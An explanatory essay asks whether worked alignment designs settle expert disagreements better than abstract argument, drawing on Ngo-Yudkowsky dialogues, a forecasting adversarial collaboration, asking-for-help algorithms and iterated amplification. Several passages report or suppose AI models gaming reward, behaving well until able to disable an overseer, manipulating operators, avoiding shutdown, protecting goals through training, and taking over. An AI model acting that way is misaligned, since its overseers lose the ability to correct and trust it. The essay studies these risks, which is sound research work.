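# Do worked designs settle disagreements about AI alignment better than abstract arguments?

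## What a worked design is, and what it could settle

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Researchers disagree about how hard this is and which proposals might work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks aligning superhuman AI is roughly beyond current human institutions. He said so on stage in August 2026, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

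Much of this dispute consists of abstract argument, meaning reasoning from general principles about AI systems that does not depend on any one specified design. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of MIRI, is a good example. It argues that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligent system will very likely act on goals, that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system with the wrong goals would be lethal. A reader can reject any of these steps, but the argument contains no mechanism to run or to check line by line. A worked design is meant to supply one. It is a proposal detailed enough for others to trace, run or prove things about, and it may be pseudocode, a formal model, a toy implementation or an explicit architecture.

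### Why proposals are hard to test

In most of machine learning, people settle disagreements about a proposal by building it and measuring the results. Alignment proposals are harder to test this way, because the systems they are meant for may be more capable than any on which people can safely try them.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) explains the difficulty in terms of ground truth. As long as a person can read the record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can fix the fault and try again. They lose that check when a system is smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex for them to follow and its flaws too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought in November 2025 that people could still check models' behavior. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment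 Science team, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode" for the same reason.

Developers cannot safely test how an AI system behaves when it could go rogue and succeed, because a direct test would give it that opportunity. Carlsmith (2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the problem to King Lear's, since people who behave well while you hold power over them may behave differently once they hold power over you. Staged versions help only while the model believes they are real. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models now understand their circumstances so well that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act unconstrained.

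Scalable oversight is a large family of proposed methods for helping people judge AI work that they could not check unaided. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science needs help from AI to give feedback that makes the report more correct. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes older proposals, including adversarial protocols, such as debate between two AI systems, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab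 using one in production. Experts have therefore had to judge these methods largely from designs, small experiments and argument.

### One proposal at five degrees of concreteness

Designs can be worked out to different degrees. A small proposal that illustrates the range is that an AI agent should ask for help when its situation is unfamiliar.

This idea is hard to object to when stated only in words, partly because it leaves open what counts as unfamiliar, whom the agent asks, and how often the agent can ask before it stops being useful.

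Anyone who writes pseudocode has to answer those questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives an algorithm in which an agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, each a rule for what to do in any situation. At random times, the agent asks a mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have done something else. The rest of the time, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose the action that policy proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. "Unfamiliar" here means "far from any stored case where the mentor did what I am about to do", which is more specific than "unlike anything I have seen" and different from "I feel unsure",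 though all three are fair readings of the verbal idea.

The next degree is a formal model with a theorem. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$, and the payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given none so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all $T$ steps without catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. Plaut and his co-authors assume local generalization, which means that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from a similar situation $x'$, the loss is at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between the two situations.

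Their first result is negative. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps has expected regret approaching 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section carries no information about the next. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, the agent must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a slight risk, but there are enough of them that the product still goes to zero.

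The positive result needs one more assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn (in one version the inputs must also be reasonably spread out). Then regret and the rate of asking both go to zero, at a speed that depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret after $T$ steps shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on the rate of asking like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. After a million steps, these are about 0.01 and 0.1 with one dimension, and about 0.52 and 0.72 with ten. With ten dimensions, then, the guarantee still permits an agent that asks most of the time and is not very safe. These are worst-case upper bounds and a real agent could do much better, but a reader who had heard only that the problem was "solvable with a mentor" would not have guessed that the guarantee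 could be this weak.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a toy implementation in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin always sat at the far right during training. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert agent whenever it was unsure, and they tried five measures of uncertainty. All five beat having no help, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. An anomaly detector did better than the five measures. Asking for help at random moments also did significantly better than the uncertainty measures, and about as well as the detector.

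To see why, they trained a separate policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. When given the raw image, it asked 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never without it. When given the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, having learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin. The algorithm above takes the distance between situations as given, but an agent that has no concept of a coin cannot measure how unusual it is to find one in the middle of a level. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark, covering several domains, for deciding when to yield control.

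Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, at realistic scale. It covers about 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That looks like the verbal idea in practice, though Claude's habit comes from training and not from Plaut's algorithm, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take that caution seriously. It tested models on matched pairs of problems that differ in whether the agent needs to intervene, for instance by asking a question. Models could spot the cases that required intervention, but they also intervened when a justified action was already available. The theorem is also entirely about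 irreversible harm, whereas Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of actions irreversible in a separate sample of traffic from agents built on its models.

So a higher degree does not always replace the one below it. The theorem covers catastrophes that no one would stage, but it does not examine the measure of similarity. CoinRun exposed that gap in a setting where nothing was at stake.

### Kinds of disagreement and four outcomes

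Whether a design can settle a disagreement depends on what the disagreement is about. Some disputes are about what a proposal means, and pseudocode is often enough to settle them. Two people who had different ideas of "unfamiliar" will find out when they read the line that computes it. Other disputes are about what follows from given assumptions, and a proof can settle those. For example, the negative theorem proves that a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization are not enough if the mentor is asked only occasional questions.

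A proof cannot establish whether its assumptions hold. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists. An AI doctor's mentor is a human doctor, but it is unclear who would mentor a system that outperforms every human at its task. Scalable oversight is largely an attempt to provide such a mentor.

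Whether results carry over to stronger systems is even harder to settle. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that fixes for faults such as deception still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is real evidence, but they chose faults that public benchmarks can measure and set scalable oversight apart as hard to supervise. The essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. The prediction allows for success on weaker systems, so such success does not count against it. The same issue divided two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who otherwise agreed more than their host expected. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that one of their remaining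 disagreements was over how relevant it is that current AIs seem fairly nice.

Finally, people disagree about which research deserves effort. A design can make a line of work look more or less promising, but the choice also depends on how much time is left and who will do the work, which a design doesn't show. It helps to ask for a person's crux, meaning a belief that, if it changed, would also change their answer to the main question. If Yudkowsky's crux is the competence of institutions, a better theorem about mentors should not change his view much.

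A worked design can settle a disagreement, narrow it, shift it or leave it unchanged. The disagreement is settled if the parties reach agreement, and narrowed if fewer points remain in dispute. It has shifted if the parties agree about the design but now dispute an assumption it needs. For example, two people might accept the theorem about mentors but start arguing over whether a superhuman system could have a mentor. The disagreement is unchanged if the design has no visible effect on it. One design can have several of these effects at once. It might settle what follows from a set of assumptions without changing a disagreement about where to spend money.

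### How to tell that an expert's view has changed

The best evidence is a pair of statements by the same person about the same claim, with dates and a reason. Hubinger provides one. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10 per cent chance that scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had cut this to 1–5 per cent, on the grounds that much larger models had stayed predictors, as he and his co-authors had argued they would. (No worked design was involved.)

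Accounts given afterwards are weaker evidence than records made at the time. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who writes as Davidad, divides his own thinking in *Dialogue* into belief systems dated 1999–2012, 2016–2023 and 2025–2026. This is unusually candid, but people tidy their memories of what they believed a decade ago.

A concession is more credible when it counts against the speaker's own work. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that a flaw her team had found made the method "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". This is one expert's change of view, and she added that her team had not established the flaw in a way that other people should necessarily believe.

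Changes of research direction are harder to fake but also harder to interpret. Barnes had stopped working on debate by then, but people leave projects for many reasons. When Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job, he told Transformer that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he expects current strategies to be enough. Without that explanation, someone could have thought he quit out of despair.

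This record is thin, consisting mostly of public posts and interviews by a small group of people who know each other. Barnes described the inventors of amplification and debate as "kind of the same group", and Leike is among the 19 people Hubinger thanks for comments on his essay. Agreement among them may reflect their social ties as much as the evidence they share. People who lose faith in an idea may never post about it, so "unchanged" means only that no change is visible. Psychologists have run into the same problem. For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, researchers invited colleagues to state publicly which of their own published findings they no longer believed, partly to remove the stigma of saying so, and also ran an anonymous survey.

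There is also no control group. Experts who read a new design were also watching models improve and reading each other's arguments, and nobody knows what they would have thought without it. Yudkowsky and Irving at least began their 2026 debate by taking turns stating beliefs while the other showed how strongly he disagreed by the height of his hand. Repeating this with the same statements at the end would be an easy way to measure how much ninety minutes of argument had changed their disagreements.

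## How far argument and observed failures have moved experts

Apart from worked designs, the main ways to change an expert's mind are argument alone and failures in real AI systems. If neither moves experts much, even a small effect from a worked design is good by comparison.

### Three sessions of argument

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, met three times on Discord to work out why they disagreed about how hard alignment is. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Each session took about four hours including breaks, and MIRI published Ngo and Yudkowsky's exchanges almost unedited, with comments by other researchers who were following the discussion.

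Yudkowsky argued that someone will have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. He thought any system able to do that must search a huge range of possible actions for those that lead to a particular outcome, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever its builders wanted. He called this kind of search consequentialism, and thought leaving it out would be as hard as training a system to drive red cars but not blue ones. Ngo agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be dangerous. But he argued that evolution shaped human brains to seek power and did little to make them good at science, so an AI trained on science might surpass people at it while remaining much worse at pursuing goals over long periods. Such an AI could then help with alignment.

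Yudkowsky often argues by looking for a step in the other person's plan that is harder than they realise, as he did with Christiano's amplification scheme in 2018. Ngo had no plan for Yudkowsky to criticise. He had no confidence in any particular method, and said the problem's difficulty could fall anywhere in a broad range. So Ngo mostly asked about Yudkowsky's model of intelligence, and the two tried out examples.

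Examples did little to resolve the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo asked about a cat catching a mouse, and guessed that the consequentialism happens somewhere between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the legs. Yudkowsky thought it was spread throughout the brain, in the many small adjustments left by past successes and failures. Ngo then asked about a highly polished poem written line by line by someone looking only a few words ahead. Yudkowsky answered with a time-travel story he had written, in which events moved toward an outcome because of the rules of the plot, without any mind steering them. He had later asked people to picture a dangerous AI as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips, but by his own account this had not worked on them either.

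Yudkowsky blamed a lack of homework. He had grasped the idea only after working through three cases (human intelligence, evolution and the story), and he did not know which exercises would help other people grasp it. In one possible exercise, which is close to a worked design, a teacher would ask someone to invent an agent that lets people press its shutdown button without trying to make them press it, show them how the attempt fails, and repeat until they see the pattern. Yudkowsky doubted that even this would be enough. He compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated machine whose error is harder to point out. If he is right, counterexamples can refute individual designs without making the people who propose them less optimistic.

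The conversation went better when Ngo described a specific system, a planner that takes an imaginary situation and a goal and returns a plan. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and might be a little safer. He then pointed out that if someone gave it the real situation as though it were imaginary, changing nothing else, it would become the dangerous system he had been describing. Ngo said they were getting closer to the same page. He then asked a narrower question, whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designing nanotechnology spent even 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators, that would be lethal. They still disagreed, but about a much more definite question than whether intelligence implies consequentialism.

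In the third session, Ngo asked for successful predictions from expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky's case relies on. The theory describes an agent as weighing outcomes by how likely they are and how much it wants them. Ngo said that a theory with such strong implications for future AI should also have told people something new that they can check now. Yudkowsky offered the prediction that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo found examples like this too shallow, and warned that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, so anyone who rejects his theory for lack of new predictions will end up relying on another theory they haven't stated.

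Yudkowsky wanted to hear Ngo's specific ideas about how an AI might avoid consequentialism so that he could refute them one by one, but they never got to those. At the end he said he was surprised by how poorly he had stayed concrete after asking for concreteness, and added that people often learn more about an abstract question by discussing a concrete one.

Ngo did succeed with one request for something specific. He asked for the hardest task that people could get an AI to do before AI became able to end the world. After some resistance, Yudkowsky instead named a task beyond that point, which was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. Ngo called this useful and thought it a reasonable bar.

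### What changed afterwards

When the third session ended, Ngo said he hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to shift after more thought, though probably not most of the way. Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he reported that the arguments about consequentialism, which had taken up most of the discussion, were less convincing than he had expected. But he had also become less optimistic about governance, and overall he now thought the risk was higher than before.

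Ngo's change of view about governance seems to have come from an exercise he set himself. He listed measures governments could take against AI risk, ranked them roughly by how much competent effort each would need, and compared that with the effort he expected from governments, which was about as much as they had put into fighting COVID. He concluded that this was too little to justify his initial optimism. So the clearest change of view in the exchange came from writing out particulars on a side topic. Ngo warned that his views were still unsettled, and he had also just spent many hours listening to a pessimist.

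Yudkowsky changed his mind about a detail in a brief exchange with Carl Shulman, one of the researchers commenting on the document. Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a maker of lithography machines. Yudkowsky said he had updated somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might take international cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second. The two then agreed that if ASML disappeared, the world could not rebuild its capacity within two years but could within ten. Shulman's point was a checkable fact about how chips are made, and Yudkowsky had no competing theory to defend.

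On the bigger questions, both Ngo and Yudkowsky credited events more than arguments with changing their views. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether Christiano's case for gradual progress had shifted his views. Yudkowsky did not remember it doing so at all, but said he had shifted a lot in response to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, and to the rise of deep learning in general. Ngo wrote that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT language models appeared. These are recollections, and a famous program may be easier to remember than a good argument, but neither man had an obvious motive for giving his opponents so little credit.

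Other people tried to find the example that Yudkowsky lacked. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* retells a conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth, about an AI that only answers questions. Wentworth argued that if someone asks it for a plan to cure cancer, most plans that would work involve acquiring resources in ways hostile to human values, so the search is dangerous even if the AI never acts on a plan.

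Ngo replied by applying the same argument to other tasks. It clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer lie somewhere in between, and the example gives no way to tell at which of them the danger begins. Ngo thought this was where he and Yudkowsky really disagreed, and that the essay had missed it. Their views on mathematics were close. Yudkowsky had commented on Ngo's write-up that he was fine with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, so the proof found with Claude in November 2026 does not count against either of them.

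By the standards used here, the sessions narrowed the disagreement a little but did not settle the main question. Each man understood the other's views better afterward, and some of the dispute moved to how quickly AI would go from useful to overwhelming.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong records of prediction, and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community.

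The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
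| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point drop among the concerned participants was less a result of the discussions than it seems. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, notes that six of these participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

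The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well, both during the project and in later surveys. They also agreed about a good deal. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned). For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the concerned 40. Much of the dispute was over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

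The institute also asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates most. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent.

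That is a small effect, but an example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why large ones are rare. A concerned participant starts at 25 per cent and considers an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent if it happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is $0.2 \times 6.2 + 0.8 \times 29.7 \approx 25$. This has to equal her starting estimate, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. So a question that could cut her estimate by three quarters will most likely raise it by less than five points. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a single question could be expected to bring the groups much closer together, they would probably disagree less already.

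The cruxes that ranked highest for the concerned group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A worked design that convincingly solved some part of alignment might therefore reassure a concerned expert without changing the view of a sceptic, who wasn't very worried about that part. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, and doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future. They said they would change their estimates in response to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

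One reader of the study responded that the concerned group may not especially like long arguments. People who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record. That seems right to me as a description of the debate, but it doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable.

For both groups, another of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because someone you trust changing their mind suggests they have learned something. Relying on trusted peers is a reasonable way to form beliefs, but it means that a design could gain acceptance throughout a community after persuading only a few of the people who checked it.

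### Explaining how something works

Neither episode compared argument with an explanation of a mechanism. The nearest controlled test comes from research on political opinion. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans for their views on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then had some participants explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects, and others list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Participants who explained the mechanism rated their own understanding lower afterwards and took more moderate positions, while those who listed reasons did not become more moderate.

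The main result has not held up, which weakens the hope that pseudocode can calm a dispute. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, with more than 300 people in each, and reported them in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Explaining a policy still made people rate their understanding lower, but it did not make their positions less extreme.

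The analogy with alignment is loose. Most members of the public who try to explain cap-and-trade discover that they can't, whereas a researcher who writes out a training scheme may produce something that works, or that others can show to be broken. The experiments also measured how extreme people's positions were, and a moderate position on alignment could easily be wrong. Still, in both settings people can recognise a gap in their understanding and keep their conclusion. Ngo did something similar when he freely agreed that he didn't understand the intuitions behind Yudkowsky's line between safe and dangerous tasks.

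In December 2022, Paul Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, discussed whether AI could help people supervise AI. Christiano set out a simplified scheme in which a planning AI makes decisions and the developers evaluate a random sample of them with the help of supervisor AIs. If the evaluations are good enough, any action that the planner knows people would reject on reflection will predictably earn a low reward. Training should then favour a planner that tries to produce good actions.

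Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge complex and dangerous plans unlike anything in its training. Christiano asked why the planner could generalise to such plans if the supervisor could not. They turned out to be picturing different systems. In Christiano's version, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same model and see the same data, so if the planner consults a calculator, both see the result. Training rewards the planner for the consequences of its plans, as judged by people with AI help, and the supervisor for the accuracy of its answers.

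Once that was clear, Alfour instead worried that the planner would become part of a larger system of AI models and their tools, which would be hard to align even if each model was fine. Christiano replied that evaluating a plan should include evaluating that effect. Alfour thought the consequences would become harder to see as the system grew more complex, and Christiano broadly agreed that techniques such as interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) would not help much with the risk Alfour had in mind. The disagreement had shifted, in the sense used here, because a few lines of description clarified the scheme and exposed a dispute over one of its assumptions. Ngo and Yudkowsky took far longer to reach anything as definite.

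### Failures in real systems

Several of these people had said beforehand that observed failures would be more persuasive than argument. Ngo expected the case for taking alignment seriously to become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of misalignment, and he thought publicising these examples would be particularly effective advocacy. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said much the same about dangerous abilities.

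Christiano told Alfour that if AI systems were gaming their reward, or behaving well only until they could get away with behaving badly, researchers could probably find evidence of it. He said that in the median case this evidence would lead to significant slowdowns. Alfour asked why new evidence should worry people when existing toy examples had not. Christiano answered that the toy examples showed only that gaming the reward was possible in principle. He thought companies would respond to more directly relevant evidence, such as a test exercise in which an AI takeover had a real chance of succeeding.

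He also described an experiment that he would expect to be compelling. Researchers would put an AI under an overseer that corrects it whenever it tries to cheat, then make the AI more capable until it could disable the overseer. If the AI behaved well until then and disabled the overseer with no earlier failed attempts, good behaviour in weaker systems would no longer be much reassurance about stronger ones. This is also a worked design, though for an experiment rather than a safe AI. It would let researchers test the abstract claim that an AI might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving.

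Alfour doubted that demonstrating bad behaviour in the laboratory would make much difference, because he expected people to dismiss it. He also didn't expect an AI to try anything in the real world until it thought it had enough power to succeed. Christiano noted that even if people accepted the demonstration, they might find the fault hard to fix or the risk hard to estimate, and the world might move on after a short delay. Language models present a further difficulty, because they are trained on so much human writing that they may behave as though their overseer were about as capable as a person, regardless of the overseer's actual abilities.

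Since then, researchers have observed failures in trained models, and at least one surprised specialists. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also became misaligned on unrelated subjects. Before releasing the result, the team asked researchers to judge how surprising various possible findings would be, with the real ones mixed in, and the respondents found the real ones highly surprising. So an observed failure can teach experts something that years of argument had not led them to expect. But the survey measured only surprise, not whether the respondents changed their view of the overall risk.

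Observed behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. An optimist could take this as a sign that training had instilled the right goals, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. People who disagree about whether training instils good goals can therefore each find support in this behaviour.

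At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report, *'Sock puppets'*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

In 2022 he had told Alfour that people objected to slowing down because existing AI systems posed an extremely minimal risk, and that they were right about the risk. The two statements are hard to compare directly, because the earlier one is about the systems of the time and the later one is about the next three years. Gaming the reward was already one of his main concerns in 2022, but he can now describe it as something models are learning to do. That change fits with observed failures having moved him, but AI also became far more capable in those four years,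 and that alone could have led him to expect the danger sooner.

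## Iterated amplification: writing out the procedure exposed different readings of it

Christiano had published a worked design of his own, iterated amplification, years before he spoke to Alfour. It is a way of training an AI system that becomes much more capable than any person while still trying to do what people want (he named an early version ALBA). By 2018 several researchers had written detailed criticisms of it, and Christiano often had to reply that he had meant something else.

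### The loop and the argument for it

The scheme needs a person, H, and a simple starting model, A[0].

```
Amplify(H, A), given a question:
    H reads the question and writes sub-questions
    copies of A answer the sub-questions
    H combines their answers into one answer

A[0] = a simple starting model
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...
    B = Amplify(H, A[n])    # slow, but more capable than A[n]
    A[n+1] = Distil(B)      # train a fast model to answer as B does
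```

Suppose H must decide whether a city should build a tram line. H might ask one copy of the model what the line would cost and another how many people would use it, then weigh the answers. H with several helpers should do better than H alone, but the team is slow because it includes a person. So the developers collect many of the team's answers and train a new model to produce answers like them directly. H then gets several copies of this better model as helpers, and the cycle repeats.

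The imaginary team that each model imitates grows quickly. If A[0] imitates H working alone, and H always asks ten sub-questions, then A[1] imitates 11 people, A[2] imitates 111, and A[6] imitates more than a million. Yet the developers need only one person and ten copies of a model to produce a training answer in any round.

If the rounds went on forever and every imitation were perfect, the result would be HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an endless tree of people who each answer a question by passing sub-questions to others like themselves. Nobody could run such a tree, but William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses it as an upper limit, reasoning that if HCH could not solve a problem, neither could any system trained by the loop.

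Christiano argues for safety by induction. If A[n] is trying to help, then H plus copies of A[n] should also be trying to help, since H is in charge and has willing assistants. That team is more capable than the model it is about to train, so it can supervise the training and catch attempts to cheat. A[n+1] should therefore be trying to help as well, and the same reasoning applies to each later model.

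Each round must preserve a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. Christiano calls this corrigibility, and he means more by it than letting people switch a system off. He hopes it tolerates errors better than a set of values does, because a model disposed to stay correctable should help people find its mistakes, while a model with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction.

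Nobody has proved any of this, although the scheme has been written out in pseudocode. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) says that a proof would need a mathematical model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, and that no existing model of that kind shows HCH working. The essay credits Christiano with offering a strategy, while other agendas offered a list of research questions, but complains that "it's plausible that this works" gives other researchers little to build on. Christiano replied that he didn't expect a formal proof either, and was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

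### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is a summary of his objections, written that March, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. His general complaint was that whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another worse. He had never seen a "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme works. This could happen because the pseudocode doesn't specify how clever H is, how long H works, how exact the imitation must be, or how anyone would catch a model that only pretends to imitate. Yudkowsky also warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding.

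Yudkowsky had once pressed Christiano to describe what an amplified system would look like without the training that compresses it. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, while nobody grasps the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, decent people who carry out steps of a computation they don't understand can't make the result decent.

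Christiano agreed that aligned parts can make a misaligned whole, and said that his argument had never assumed otherwise. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures inside a system. His plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. This answers the objection as Yudkowsky first put it, but the plan now depends on whether H can organise the helpers that way.

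As a test case, Yudkowsky asked how any number of workers who each start the day knowing arithmetic and can reach algebra by the evening could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This technique for training neural networks uses second derivatives without computing all of them. He picked it because a beginner can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but no everyday metaphor explains the technique well enough for someone to design anything with it. He expected the workers to succeed only by mechanically running a program that none of them understood, in which case the program's aims rather than the workers' would determine the outcome.

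Christiano proposed running the experiment. He couldn't use this example because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, and he didn't know Yudkowsky's view well enough to say which other tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder. But he thought they disagreed about whether people can split up cognitive work, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. In the comments, he predicted good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about progress two years later, Christiano said it was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

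In one discussion in the comments, Christiano used numbers to show that what sounded like a doubt about amplification as a whole was a doubt about how little time each person would have. A reader doubted that amplification could safely solve a problem that takes a brilliant scientist a year, such as how to run a human mind on a computer. Christiano asked whether the reader thought that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could not match one scientist working for a year. The reader agreed that it would be surprising if they couldn't, but had doubts about a trillion scientists working for ten minutes each. A week is long enough to absorb what earlier workers have found and add to it, but ten minutes is not, so the knowledge would end up spread across the system without any one scientist having it all.

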